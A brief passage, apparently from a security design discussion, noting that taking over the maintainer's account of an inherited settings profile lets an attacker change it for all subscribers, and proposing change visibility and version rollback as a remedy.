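An attacker can change an inherited profile for all its subscribers by taking over one account, that of the person who maintains the settings. The platform could show subscribers every change and let them return to an earlier version.
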